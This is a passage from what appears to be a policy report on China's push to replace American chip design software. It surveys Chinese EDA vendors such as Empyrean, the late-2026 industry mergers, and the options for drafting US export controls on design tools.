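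Users may be more valuable to a toolmaker than money. A government can tell state-owned chip designers to try domestic tools, and it can pay for the chips that fail. This is fairly cheap on an old process. University researchers estimate that a production-ready 130 nm design costs $5 million, so ten complete failures would cost $50 million, less than writing one software module. A startup with no record of successful chips can't make that offer. Foreign export controls also push designers toward domestic tools, at no cost to the government, because a designer that can't buy the best tool no longer compares the domestic one with it.

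A government can also get toolmakers and foundries to work together. Randall wrote in 2019 that Chinese toolmakers often saw a new process only after the foundry had finished developing it, and even then sometimes only in part. Kleinhans expects Chinese foundries to be more willing than foreign ones to work with inferior domestic tools. They also have a growing commercial reason to help build substitutes, because their Chinese customers might lose their American software. Between the first half of 2016 and the first half of 2022, Chinese customers' share of SMIC's revenue rose from under half to nearly 70 percent, while the company's shipments almost tripled to 2.57 million wafers.

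Finally, a government can push firms that each have one module to merge. This copies what the big three did through acquisitions, and it puts the engineers for both tools under one manager. The merged company still has to build a shared data model so that the tools give consistent results. Buying the missing module abroad is harder. In 2022 the British government blocked a Chinese company's purchase of Pulsic, a British toolmaker, on national security grounds.

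A state-backed firm that sells only in China also faces less risk from American courts. An injunction like the one against ATopTech has little force there, so the firm's tool can accept PrimeTime's commands and engineers can keep using their scripts. If the firm sells in the United States, it faces the same legal risk as any other company.

| | Startup | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Enough for about one module | Enough for a full set, if the government concentrates it |
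| Patience | Until investors want a sale or a stock market listing | Decades, if political support lasts |
| Users | Must persuade each one to take a risk | Can direct some users and pay for their failures |
| Foundry data | Depends on a foundry's spare time or a big customer's backing | Early access at domestic foundries, little at foreign ones |
| Likely end | A larger vendor buys it, or it keeps a small category | A usable set for domestic processes, or a protected set that few engineers want |

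### A plausible order of copying

No government has published a sequence for this work that others could follow. The order below is an inference from what each tool needs, and only the first step has much direct evidence.

1. Tools for analogue chips and mature processes. An analogue chip such as a power regulator has far fewer transistors than a processor, and engineers draw much of it by hand. The set therefore needs a good drawing program, a circuit simulator and a checker, but no synthesis and little automatic placement. In 2019 and again in 2022, analogue was the only type of chip for which Empyrean, China's largest toolmaker, had a complete flow.
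2. Library measurement and design-rule checking. The circuit simulator from the first step does most of the work of measuring a cell library. Foundries with mature processes already have the transistor data and the rules, and developers can compare a new checker with a trusted one on thousands of old layouts.
3. Synthesis, placement and routing. These need the most code and the most links. They also need reliable cell libraries, which the second step supplies. Open-source programs offer a starting point, but the tools only become good after designers have used them on many different chips.
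4. Sign-off at advanced nodes. The developer needs measurements from a process that is still changing, mistakes cost tens of millions of dollars, and customers want a long record of successful chips.

Simulation and formal verification of RTL code can go ahead at any time, because they need nothing from a foundry.

A startup would probably build the tools in a different order than a state would. Magma and ATopTech both started with placement and routing, which needs less help from a foundry than rule checking does. A state that can get its own foundries to write or approve new rule files can build the rule checker early, and every later design needs one.

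A tool that comes early in this order may not win customers early. Cadence's Virtuoso dominates analogue design, and Kundojjala and colleagues see no credible competitor to it. A copy may be good enough for a domestic power-chip company long before a leading designer would give up Virtuoso. Export controls can also change the order, because China has a strong reason to work next on any tool Washington withholds, even one it would otherwise have left for later.

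### How a state programme fails, and how outsiders could tell

The easiest mistake for a state is to fund too many firms to do the same job. Kleinhans cites estimates that China had 30 to 50 or more EDA companies in 2022. If they shared the country's 4,500 specialists evenly, each would have 90 to 150, about enough to write one module in four years. Ten firms that all write a circuit simulator would occupy 1,000 engineers, two-thirds of the number needed to write a whole set of 15 modules at once. Two or three competing attempts are probably worth paying for, since nobody knows in advance which will work. Outside observers would see wasteful duplication as many product launches for the same easy steps, few or none for extraction or timing sign-off, and hardly any mergers.

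Protection can also keep poor tools in use. Randall warned that a blanket rule to buy Chinese tools could delay chips, make them worse and discourage innovation, and that support without milestones would create inefficient firms that depend on the state. Sales to foreign customers, who are free to choose, are a better test of a tool's quality than domestic market share, which rises even when designers are told to buy the tool. Kleinhans notes that the Chinese firm Primarius made about half of its 2021 revenue abroad, which would be hard to do with poor tools. If foreign customers avoid a firm for political reasons, outsiders could instead compare the size, speed and delays of chips designed with domestic and American tools.

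Weak feedback is harder for outsiders to detect. A company can buy a domestic licence to please the government and leave it unused while its engineers keep using old or pirated American software. The toolmaker then earns revenue but gets no bug reports. Randall described piracy of these tools as widespread in China and thought it might make the government less eager to fund domestic ones. The Panda design system, which came out of a Chinese state effort in the mid-1980s, may have had no users at all, since Randall had never come across a company that used it. Signs of real use include named chips that customers designed with the tool and then sold, repeat orders from private companies, and frequent updates that fix specific problems. Sales without any of these would suggest that the toolmaker is getting little feedback.

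Even a well-run programme can stall if its toolmakers have no access to a leading foundry, because their tools would then improve only for domestic processes. Outsiders would see product announcements stop at the same node for years, research papers rely on academic kits such as ASAP7 for anything newer, and no Chinese tools on TSMC's certification lists for its latest processes.

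## How far China's replacement has got, module by module

Chinese vendors sell complete sets of design tools for analogue and memory chips, and a Chinese rule checker has run the final checks on thousands of chips. For large digital chips, they have most of the modules, but placement and routing is still weak, and few of the sign-off tools have a foundry's certificate for an advanced process. Establishing this takes some work because vendors often announce that a tool "supports" a node without explaining what they mean.

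### What "supports 14 nm" can mean

A vendor could make this claim in at least four situations:

1. Demonstration: the tool has read the files for a 14 nm process and produced a result, perhaps on a sample design.
2. Certification: a foundry has checked the tool's results for one design step and accepts them.
3. One finished chip: a customer has used the tool on a real design, and the chip works.
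4. Routine production: many customers use the tool on one chip after another and keep paying for it.

To find out which one applies, a reader can ask which step the tool performs, which foundry certified it, who uses it and how much revenue it earns.

The main product of Easy-Logic, a Shenzhen company, supports 5 nm, according to 证券时报's *301269，宣布重要收购！* (2026). The tool corrects a chip's logic late in the design, when starting again would waste months of work. This mostly means changing gates in a netlist, which depends much less on the manufacturing process than extraction or rule checking does, so supporting 5 nm is a weaker claim for this tool than it would be for an extractor.

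Easy-Logic has nearly 100 customers, but its 2025 revenue was only CNY 32 million (about $4.8 million), according to *关于对外投资暨收购奇捷科技（深圳）有限公司控制权的公告* (2026), a stock exchange filing by Empyrean (华大九天). If all 100 customers were still paying, they paid $48,000 each on average. A chip design company typically spends more than that per engineer on tools, IP and verification. The number of customers is good evidence that Easy-Logic's product works and is in regular use, but customers buy it as a small addition to other tools.

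Eight of Empyrean's tools are certified under ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, two safety standards that matter to designers of car chips, but these certificates don't show that a tool's results match a foundry's process. Empyrean's annual report for 2025 lists foundry certificates separately and names only three tools that have one (华大九天, 2026).

### What each module has reached

Empyrean publishes more detail than its Chinese rivals, so it takes up much of the table below. Most of the entries come from that annual report and from the company's report for the first half of 2025, 华大九天 (2025).

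| Module | Chinese supplier | Evidence | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit simulation | Empyrean (ALPS), Primarius | Foundry certificates for ALPS at 8, 5 and 4 nm | Certified, and in wide use for memory chips |
| RTL simulation | Empyrean (Hima Sim), UniVista, X-Epic | Empyrean launched its tool in 2025 | On sale, extent of use unclear |
| Prototyping and emulation | S2C, Yake Hongyu | Kleinhans called S2C's prototyping globally competitive in 2022 | Commercial use |
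| Logic synthesis | Empyrean | On its product list by mid-2025 | On sale, but weak in logic optimisation |
| Late logic changes | Easy-Logic | Nearly 100 customers | Commercial use |
| Placement, clock tree and routing | Giga-DA | Origins in ATopTech and Avatar | Unclear |
| Library measurement | Empyrean (Liberal) | A leading foreign company bought one version | Commercial use |
| Extraction | Empyrean (RCExplorer) | Safety certificate only | On sale |
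| Timing sign-off | Empyrean (Hima Time) | Launched in 2025 | On sale |
| Power sign-off | Empyrean (Patron, Hima EMIR) | Foundry certificate for Patron at 14 nm | Certified for transistor-level analysis |
| Design-rule checking | Empyrean (Argus) | Foundry certificate at 28 nm, thousands of chips checked | Routine production |

Chinese tools that depend more on the foundry are certified for older nodes. Empyrean's circuit simulator, which mainly needs standard transistor models, is certified down to 4 nm. Its rule checker, which needs the foundry's full set of rules, is certified only at 28 nm.

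Empyrean doesn't name the foundries that issued its certificates, but Samsung probably issued at least one. Samsung has an 8 nm process and TSMC doesn't, and Kleinhans lists Empyrean as an official partner of Samsung's foundry in 2022. The 4 nm certificate is therefore weak evidence of what a designer could do with Chinese tools and a Chinese foundry.

Argus has the most limited certificate but the best record of use. Empyrean says leading Chinese foundries have made it their standard rule checker for the final steps before manufacture. If so, it is a real alternative to Siemens's Calibre for at least some Chinese processes, though Empyrean doesn't specify which.

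Hima Time, the timing analyser, does much worse on the four questions. Empyrean claims, based on its own comparison, that it is as accurate as the industry's benchmark tool and 30 percent faster. The tool may well be good, but Empyrean gives no foundry certificate, named customer or revenue for it.

There is better outside evidence for Primarius, which specialises in transistor models and circuit simulation. Kleinhans cites a news report that its customers include Samsung, TSMC and the American memory maker Micron. Semitronix, another listed vendor, mainly helps factories find out why chips fail. 证券时报's *EDA龙头业绩出炉* (2026) puts its revenue at CNY 341 million in the first half of 2026, up 39 percent, but that figure includes test equipment, so it is a poor measure of China's progress in design software.

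UniVista and X-Epic concentrate on checking RTL code, which they can do without a foundry's data. Only Empyrean, Primarius and Semitronix had listings on mainland exchanges by August 2026, so outsiders know less about UniVista's and X-Epic's sales. Xpeedic simulates how signals behave in packages and radio circuits, so its tools are more useful for the parts around a processor than for designing the processor's logic. Cadence named both X-Epic and Xpeedic as emerging competitors in its 2021 annual report, which is some evidence that they matter, although companies tend to list every possible competitor in risk warnings to investors.

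Huawei made the best-known claim. TrendForce's *China’s EDA Self-Sufficiency Tops 10% in 2024* (2025) cites an EE Times China report that Huawei and local vendors had built tools for 14 nm and above, and that Huawei confirmed in 2023 that it had fully validated them. "14 nm and above" includes every older process, so the claim could be true even if the tools work far better at 28 nm than at 14 nm. Huawei is a demanding user, which makes the claim more credible. But the account doesn't list the design steps covered, or identify a foundry or a chip designed with these tools alone. It is evidence that the tools have got beyond demonstration, but not that they are in routine production use.

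In October 2025 Qiyunfang, an affiliate of the Chinese equipment maker SiCarrier, presented two design programs at a trade fair in Shenzhen. The programs draw circuit diagrams and lay out circuit boards, so they don't replace any module in the table.

### Market share, revenue and staff

The shares below come from Reinsch and Junusova, except for TrendForce's estimate for 2024 and Empyrean's count of its own tools.

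| Measure | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Big three's share of the Chinese market | 2021 | 90% |
| | 2023 | About 80% |
| Chinese vendors' share of the Chinese market | 2018 | 6.2% |
| | 2020 | 11.5% |
| | 2022 | 12.5% |
| | 2024 | Above 10% |
| Empyrean's share of the Chinese market | 2024 | 6% |
| Tool categories that Chinese vendors cover | 2023 | About 70% |
| Main types of digital tool that Empyrean covers | End of 2025 | 80% |

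The reported shares of 90 percent for the big three in 2021 and about 12 percent for Chinese vendors add up to more than 100 percent, even before counting other foreign companies. Analysts probably define the market differently.

Empyrean's revenue gives a rough check on Chinese vendors' combined share of the Chinese market. *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (吴 and 胡 2025, China Galaxy Securities) forecasts a market of CNY 22.2 billion in 2026, after growth of 20 percent, which implies CNY 18.5 billion in 2025. Empyrean's 2025 revenue was CNY 1.32 billion, or about 7 percent of that. This slightly overstates its share, because some of its sales are abroad. If Empyrean still earns about half of what all Chinese vendors earn, as the table suggests, their combined share was around 15 percent.

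The Chinese government had aimed for 22 percent by 2025. This would have required sales of about CNY 4.1 billion, three times Empyrean's revenue, so China probably missed the target.

The percentages for tool categories give each type of tool equal weight, whether it is excellent or barely usable, so they are useful for finding gaps but not for judging quality.

Empyrean's revenue grew from $84 million in 2021 to CNY 1.48 billion, about $222 million, in the twelve months to September 2026. It had 687 employees in 2021, by Kleinhans's count. By June 2026 it had 1,527, including 1,128 in research and development, according to 张 (2026), in *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技 股价较年内高点回撤37%*. By the earlier estimate, about 9,000 Synopsys engineers work on chip design software, some of them in customer support.

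Empyrean's revenue grew by 21 percent in 2024, 8 percent in 2025 and 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Some of that revenue comes from services rather than software, including transistor models, PDKs and test chips for foundries. Services made up CNY 115 million of the CNY 1.22 billion in 2024, according to 华泰研究's *产品线持续拓宽，EDA 份额提升可期* (2025). In the first half of 2026, services revenue grew by 54 percent to CNY 103 million, as 中财网's *华大九天打通EDA全流程 韬定律加速国产替代* (2026) reports, and accounted for more than half of the company's growth. This revenue doesn't prove that customers are switching tools, but the work could help Empyrean more than the revenue suggests, because the company's engineers see the data that its tools need.

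### The deals of late 2026

China has too few engineers to staff its many EDA companies. Reinsch and Junusova count 82 Chinese firms among 140 worldwide, and only seven of the Chinese firms have more than 200 employees. In November 2026, two deals began to combine some of these firms.

On 1 November, Empyrean announced a plan to buy 50.4 percent of Easy-Logic from its founder, Wei Xing, for CNY 219 million. Li (2026), in *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*, converts this to about $32.9 million. The purchase would raise Empyrean's stake to 73.9 percent. The parties had not yet signed the agreement when Empyrean announced the plan.

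Empyrean says its purchase of Easy-Logic fills a gap in digital logic optimisation. But Empyrean already listed a logic synthesis tool in mid-2025, and optimisation is a large part of logic synthesis. Empyrean could therefore list a type of tool as covered while considering its own version inadequate. Easy-Logic's engineers, who have won international contests in EDA algorithms, may be more valuable to Empyrean than Easy-Logic's existing product.

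The price values Easy-Logic at about CNY 435 million, or 13 times its 2025 revenue. That is slightly more than the estimated 12 times revenue that Synopsys paid for Ansys, even though Easy-Logic still makes a loss. A Chinese founder with one good module can now sell it for a decent price at home, much as an American founder can.

On 13 November, S2C and Yake Hongyu announced that they were merging into HyperS2C. Both make hardware for testing a design before manufacture. A prototyping machine loads the design onto large reprogrammable chips so programmers can run software on it early. An emulator is usually slower but lets engineers see more clearly what goes wrong inside the design. S2C has spent 21 years in this field and was one of the first three companies in the world to sell prototyping tools, according to 东方财富网's *国产数字EDA新平台“新禹思”启航 大湾区基金联手华大九天打造并购投资新模式* (2026). Yake Hongyu adds experience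 in emulation.

The merger strengthens verification, to which Easy-Logic adds little. Zhang Xinhai, chairman of the state-backed Greater Bay Area fund that organised it, called digital front-end tools the weakest link in China's toolchain. He had a deal to promote, but if he is right, limits on Chinese foundries explain only part of the gap, since front-end tools need no foundry data. The machines may still depend on American supply, because the largest reprogrammable chips come from American companies.

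### Where the money and the orders come from

China Electronics Corporation (CEC), a state-owned group, is on both sides of the HyperS2C deal. It helped set up the Greater Bay Area fund and, at the end of 2025, owned 33.9 percent of Empyrean through two subsidiaries. Empyrean and a fund for state-owned enterprises led an investment of CNY 500 million (about $75 million) in HyperS2C. Using the invented figures from earlier, that is slightly more than the cost of writing one module.

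The Big Fund, China's national fund for the chip industry, owns 8.3 percent of Empyrean. State-owned entities among Empyrean's ten largest shareholders together held 48.8 percent. The Big Fund has also invested in UniVista, which had raised over $404 million by 2022, while X-Epic had raised over $180 million. Some early money came from foreign companies. Synopsys held 20 percent of Amedac, a Chinese joint venture that began in 2019, and Intel's investment arm backed a startup called IC Bench.

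The stock market has helped Empyrean at least as much as direct grants. Its 2022 listing raised CNY 3.55 billion, about $530 million, and it had spent CNY 2.91 billion of that by the end of 2025, according to its notice on the use of the proceeds (华大九天, 2026). One upgrade of its circuit simulation and digital tools cost CNY 518 million, about $78 million. At the end of October 2026 the company was worth CNY 47 billion, or 36 times its 2025 revenue, so raising more money shouldn't be hard.

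Empyrean received CNY 76 million in grants and tax refunds in the first half of 2025, equal to 15 percent of its revenue, and spent 73 percent of its revenue on research. In the first nine months of 2026, it reported a profit of CNY 27 million, but 张 notes that this included CNY 53 million in government grants. Without grants and other one-off items, it would have lost CNY 31 million. Its state owners can probably tolerate such thin profits for longer than private investors would.

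Orders are harder to trace than investments. Empyrean has over 700 customers, including leading Chinese memory makers, and more than 90 percent of the country's flat-panel companies use its tools. Panel makers bring in revenue, but they don't test the digital tools, because a display needs a much simpler circuit than a processor. State ownership may bring in other customers. Reinsch and Junusova report that CEC took control of Empyrean after the United States added it to the Entity List, partly so that Empyrean could benefit from CEC's ties to the government and state-owned firms. They call the results uncertain.

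Foundries can create demand for a tool without a formal purchasing rule. When a foundry checks every incoming design with Argus, its customers have a good reason to use Argus too, so that they find the same errors first. The Wire China reports that the brief US ban in 2025 also benefited Chinese developers.

### What is still missing

In its report for the first half of 2025, Empyrean names eight stages of digital design, from building the cell library to assembling the final layout, and its product list covers all of them except placement and routing. This supports a weaker claim than the one in a broker's note, which 中财网 summarised in September 2026 as saying that Empyrean had "basically" completed a domestic toolchain for digital design.

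Empyrean has an automatic layout tool, Andes AMS, but it is for analogue chips with small digital parts. Li (2026), in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, reports that the company's latest deals also target placement and routing, so Empyrean also seems to see a gap there.

This gap is only one stage in eight, but it affects other stages too, because Empyrean can't fully tune its synthesis, extraction and timing tools to work with a router it doesn't have. It could use another developer's router, perhaps from Giga-DA or the open-source iEDA, but the two developers would then have to work together to tune the links between their tools.

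The other large gap is sign-off at advanced nodes. TSMC certifies tools in 13 or 14 categories for each of its recent processes. Empyrean lists certificates for three tools, none of them for timing or extraction, and only its circuit simulator is certified below 14 nm. The list in its annual report for 2025 is the same as the one from mid-2025. Certification takes time, so a few months without a new certificate don't prove much, but there is no sign yet of the rapid progress that some of the company's announcements suggest.

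Chinese foundries limit how fast this can change. TrendForce argues that China's lack of experience in advanced manufacturing makes it hard to develop reliable tools for advanced processes. Foundries with little advanced capacity also make fewer advanced chips, so toolmakers get fewer bug reports. TSMC and Samsung may be more cautious about supplying Empyrean with data on processes that no Chinese foundry has, because the company is on the Entity List.

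Within China, access seems much better. Empyrean says its PDKs cover over 70 percent of Chinese foundries' process nodes, and that it has tested basic IP, such as cell libraries, on real chips from 180 nm down to China's most advanced process. It therefore has at least some of the data needed to build sign-off tools for that process.

The limits on foundries also affect what the vendors build. Empyrean is investing heavily in tools for stacking chips, which can improve performance without smaller transistors. It also plans tools for 韬定律, an approach promoted by Huawei that tries to speed up chips by reducing delays instead of shrinking features. Empyrean expects Easy-Logic's technology to help with this. If the approach works, Chinese designers could get more out of older processes, but the chips would still need ordinary placement, routing and timing analysis on every layer.

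## How to write a control on design software

A control on design software has to define which sales need an export licence. Lawmakers can define them by what the software does, what the customer will use it for, who the customer is, or where the customer is located. The United States has used all four methods on China, with very different results.

To see the differences, suppose a firm in Shenzhen designs a brake controller for cars at 28 nm and an AI accelerator at 7 nm, and Chinese foundries make both. Its engineers share one set of American tools, and an office server issues licence keys to whoever needs a program that day. Assume Washington wants to stop the accelerator but not the brake controller.

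| Line drawn by | Brake controller | AI accelerator | Who has to judge | Do allies apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feature (GAAFET) | No licence needed | No licence needed at 7 nm | The vendor, about its own product | Yes, they agreed the text |
| End use | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed if the vendor knows about the chip | The vendor, about its customer | It is a US rule |
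| Customer | Licence needed if the firm is listed | Licence needed if the firm is listed | US agencies | It is a US list |
| Destination | Licence needed | Licence needed | US licensing officers | It would be a US rule unless others joined |

American export rules also apply to American software abroad, so a distributor in Europe can't lawfully resell it to a listed Chinese firm without a US licence. Allies' agreement therefore matters less for controls on design software than for controls on lithography machines, at least while all the leading software vendors are in the United States.

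### By technical feature

The main American control of this kind is ECCN 3D006, an entry on the export control list. It began in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on arms and civilian goods with military uses. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), all 42 members agreed on the control in December 2021. BIS published the American version on 15 August 2022, and it took effect on 14 October.

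The entry covers software "specially designed" for developing chips with GAAFETs, the transistors used at about 3 nm and below. The software must also be specially designed either to turn RTL code into a GDSII layout (or an equivalent format) or to optimise power or timing.

Neither of the Shenzhen firm's chips has GAAFETs, so 3D006 doesn't affect the firm. That would change if it moved its accelerator to 2 nm.

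Even at 2 nm, entry 3D006 may leave out some important tools. Read literally, it could exclude design-rule checkers, because they don't turn code into a layout or optimise anything, yet one of them, Siemens's Calibre, is among the hardest tools to replace. When BIS asked companies which features suit GAAFET design, its suggestions included synthesis, placement, routing, clock trees, timing, power and signal quality, but not rule checking.

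The phrase "specially designed" causes more trouble. In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that vendors often sell these tools as modules, and that the tools are distinguished by whether they can design circuits with particular transistors, not by the type of chip. Because information about those capabilities may be proprietary, BIS admitted that it can be difficult to tell which software is specially designed. The same router, for instance, may handle both a 28 nm chip and a 2 nm chip, with different process files.

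The vendors raised the same problem. Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022) reports that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens jointly asked BIS to explain publicly how the definition applies to 3D006. Synopsys also wanted BIS to confirm that two general exemptions were available. Roughly, one covers software that does the same job as an uncontrolled product already in production, and the other software developed for use with both controlled and uncontrolled items.

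These exemptions could decide how much the control covers. If BIS interpreted them broadly, a vendor could argue that nearly any general-purpose router was exempt. If BIS rejected them, an ordinary router might become a controlled item as soon as its developers added GAAFET support. Either way, the vendor has to classify its product first and knows far more about the code than BIS does.

In September 2024 the United States extended the GAAFET controls from software to know-how. By then it was working with a smaller group of allies outside Wassenaar, which includes Russia and decides by consensus. A June 2026 legal briefing to the ESD Alliance (2026) lists the new entry as 3E905, which covers GAAFET technology. In export law, "technology" means information such as drawings, manuals and test results, so the entry probably covers much of what a foundry puts in a PDK for a GAAFET process.

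Controls on know-how also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee who isn't a permanent resident legally counts as an export. BIS therefore issued a general licence that lets some GAAFET work continue but requires reports to the government. SIA (2024), the American chip industry's trade association, asked BIS to clarify several of the reporting requirements.

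A government that wants to separate the Shenzhen firm's accelerator from a 28 nm brake controller by technical feature should look at packaging and patterning before transistor type. An AI accelerator usually shares a package with stacked memory, and a 7 nm layout needs multi-patterning, while the brake controller needs neither. In December 2024 BIS added control-list entries for both kinds of design software. According to the ESD Alliance briefing, 3D992 covers software for advanced packages that combine several chips, and 3D993 includes software for multi-patterning. Being on the list doesn't mean that every sale to China needs a licence, because that also depends on the reason for the control and on the buyer.

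Any technical threshold can become outdated. BIS used to define advanced memory chips by half-pitch, a measure of how closely the lines on a chip are spaced. Factories could fit much more memory into the same area, by using more compact cells or stacking them, without crossing the threshold. In December 2024 BIS replaced the half-pitch threshold with limits on cell area and memory density.

### By end use

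A control based on end use depends on what the customer will design with the tool, not on the tool itself. The main rule is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It requires a licence for any chip design software when the exporter knows that someone will use it to design an advanced-node chip for production in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covers TCAD, which is software that simulates manufacturing processes and transistors. A logic chip counts as "advanced-node" if it is made at about 16 nm or below, or if its transistors aren't flat.

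This fits Washington's aim for the Shenzhen firm much better than 3D006 does. The 7 nm accelerator needs a licence, and the requirement covers all the tools, including the rule checker. The 28 nm brake controller normally doesn't need one.

But the rule depends on what the vendor knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a vendor can't avoid having it by deliberately ignoring the facts. Vendors often have a fair idea of what their customers are doing. If an engineer asks for help with a 7 nm rule file, the vendor can hardly claim to believe that the firm designs only older kinds of chips, such as those in brake controllers. The vendor of an RTL simulator may learn much less, because RTL code doesn't specify which process the chip will use.

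BIS also publishes "red flags", or warning signs that an exporter has to resolve before going ahead. Several of those it added in December 2024 could apply to software:

- The order comes from a distributor, and the exporter doesn't know who will use the item.
- A new customer has the same senior managers or technical leaders as a company on the Entity List.
- A new customer wants something that the supplier designed or modified for a customer now on the list.

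The shared tools are a harder problem. Once the vendor knows that engineers will use its router for the accelerator, it needs a licence to supply that router, even if they mostly use it for the brake controller. The firm could move the brake team into a separate company with its own keys and a written promise not to design advanced chips. The vendor would then have to decide whether to believe the promise, and it would have a financial reason to believe it.

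A government could make such promises easier to check by requiring keys that work only with files for older processes. This would probably work best for rule checkers, because their rule files use proprietary languages and foundries can encrypt them. It would work less well for placement and routing, where customers could disguise the process by editing files in open formats.

The rule also has gaps, and its scope is unclear in places. It covers only chips made in China and other embargoed countries, so it wouldn't apply if the firm had its accelerator made in Taiwan. The US government would then have to rely on its separate controls on chips and foundries.

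Two neighbouring paragraphs may also affect the brake controller. One covers items for developing or producing chips at a factory that makes advanced-node chips. The other covers chip-related items, including design software, when the exporter doesn't know whether the factory makes such chips. The wording is clumsy and leaves it unclear how far these paragraphs apply to design work done elsewhere. BIS treats each factory building separately unless connected buildings make chips together, so whether the brake controller's designers need a licence could depend on how the foundry arranged its buildings.

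If the vendor does apply for a licence, the application will probably fail. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, sets a presumption of denial for customers headquartered in China. But a German carmaker's design office in Shanghai would get a presumption of approval.

As an exception, BIS decides licence applications case by case when a foreign-made product outside these controls does the same job as the American one. The text doesn't exclude Chinese products, so a vendor could argue that a Chinese circuit simulator, which already has certificates down to 4 nm, justifies a licence for an American one. The argument would be weaker for a router. If BIS accepted this reasoning, the control would loosen one tool at a time as China developed replacements.

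### Licence keys, updates and the cloud

Export law was written for cargo, so its rules fit downloadable software poorly. When 3D006 took effect, BIS gave exporters a month to complete deliveries of software already "on dock for loading, on lighter, laden aboard an exporting carrier". Customers also had 60 days between publication and enforcement to download whatever they wanted.

Once a customer has downloaded the software, the vendor controls its use mainly through the licence key, which lets the customer run the program for a set time. The December 2024 rule made explicit BIS's position that a key has the same classification as the software it unlocks, and that issuing or renewing a key needs an export licence if exporting the software does. The rule took effect on 2 December, three days before its official publication, so customers had no time to stock up.

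Suppose BIS puts the Shenzhen firm on the Entity List in January, and the firm's current keys run until the following June. The rule doesn't cancel those keys, but the vendor needs an export licence to renew them, even though the firm has used the same program lawfully for years. If BIS had already granted a licence for the software, that licence would normally cover keys until the licence expired, but not upgrades.

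The length of the keys therefore determines how quickly a control works. If customers hold three-year keys that started at evenly spread dates, a third of the keys expire in the first year, and the average customer has 18 months left. With one-year keys, the average falls to six months. A government that wants a credible threat could limit new keys for Chinese customers to one year. But every renewal would remind those customers to look for a Chinese supplier.

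Some keys unlock extra features in a program that already runs, and those features can turn an uncontrolled program into a controlled one. BIS kept its existing policies for such keys and asked for comments on them.

Online access is a larger gap. The ESD Alliance briefing points out that providing software as a service isn't inherently an export, although downloading the software, or creating technology with it, may be controlled. An engineer in Shenzhen could in principle run a routing program on a server in another country without receiving a copy. The finished layout might still count as controlled technology when it reached China, but a vendor would find that much harder to track than a key. A new rule should specify whether remote use counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this for rented AI computing in November 2026, but didn't mention design software in its summary of that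 rule.

### By customer

An Entity List entry blocks software from going to a named buyer. The entry usually covers everything subject to US export law, so if the Shenzhen firm were listed, its brake team would lose new license keys, updates and support along with the accelerator team.

This is the easiest line for a vendor to follow, because it only has to check names. The difficult judgement falls to a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

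BIS can adjust such measures, as it did with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. It listed ZTE in March 2016 for breaking sanctions on Iran, eased the restrictions with a temporary licence within weeks, and removed the company from the list a year later after it pleaded guilty. In April 2018 BIS imposed a denial order, which is stricter and bars almost all dealings in American goods and software, then lifted it that July after a new settlement. A company that expects such a quick reversal has less reason to spend years replacing its tools.

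BIS listed Huawei in May 2019 together with 68 affiliates, including its chip design arm HiSilicon. It had to name the affiliates because an entry didn't automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore get around the controls by registering a new subsidiary, which takes far less time than adding one to the list.

In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap by extending listings to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. It suspended the change that November for one year as part of a trade truce with China. The guidelines for the change were still in the rulebook in July 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Control Policy*, and the suspension was due to end in November 2026 unless the governments extended it. Empyrean's planned purchase would raise its stake in Easy-Logic well above half, so Easy-Logic would share Empyrean's restrictions under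 the ownership rule.

Empyrean is an unusual target because it makes design software. Its listing in December 2024 cuts it off from American supply, which may include the trusted tools it would like to test its own against, but it can still sell its tools in China and elsewhere. Yet Empyrean claims to have compared its new timing analyser with the industry's benchmark tool. It may have used an older licence key, or a customer may have run the comparison. Listing a toolmaker doesn't remove the American programs its customers already have.

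The Entity List also doesn't restrict companies that haven't been named on it. A startup can design accelerators for years before US officials notice it, and the list won't hinder it if it needs only unlisted partners and ordinary tools. Foreign software is a smaller gap. US law usually covers sales of a foreign-written tool to China only if more than 25 percent of the tool is controlled American content, or if a special rule on products of American technology applies. A European or Japanese vendor whose tool falls below that threshold could supply a listed company, unless its own government objected.

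### By destination

The bluntest option is to require a licence for all design software sold to China, including tools for old processes. Senator Cotton and Representative McCaul argued for this, and BIS briefly came close to it by letter in May 2025. Vendors would no longer have to guess what a tool was specially designed for or what its user was planning.

The Shenzhen firm would need a licence for both chips. Another company would need one for a washing machine controller, and so would a student designing a first chip. BIS would have to decide which of these to allow, and a licensing officer would know no more about the firm's real plans than the vendor does. Refusing nearly everything would make the decisions simple, but Synopsys alone could lose roughly $750 million a year in revenue from China, counting IP sales but not Ansys.

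The drafters would also have to decide whether the control applies to offices in China, to companies headquartered there, or to both. A rule based on location would cover the German carmaker's office in Shanghai but miss a Shenzhen firm's office in Singapore, and a rule based on headquarters would do the opposite. BIS could combine the two by requiring a licence in both cases and approving the carmaker's application by default, much as it does under the end-use rule.

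Unlike the other controls, a destination control catches unknown startups and firms that hide what they are designing. But it pushes designers toward domestic tools at 28 nm, where those tools are most likely to be good enough.

### The rules in December 2026

The United States currently combines three of these lines. Technical entries cover GAAFET design and a few other functions, the end-use rule covers advanced chips made in China, and the Entity List covers named companies. The United States has no general licence requirement for design software sold to China.

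*US Extends AI Export Controls to Chip Design Software* (Hart, 2026) reported in September that new controls announced that week covered design tools. The article names no rule, ECCN or official document, so it isn't good evidence that the law changed. The industry briefing in June listed no new rule on design software for 2026, and none of the four main changes that Morrison Foerster identifies in the November rule concerns such software.

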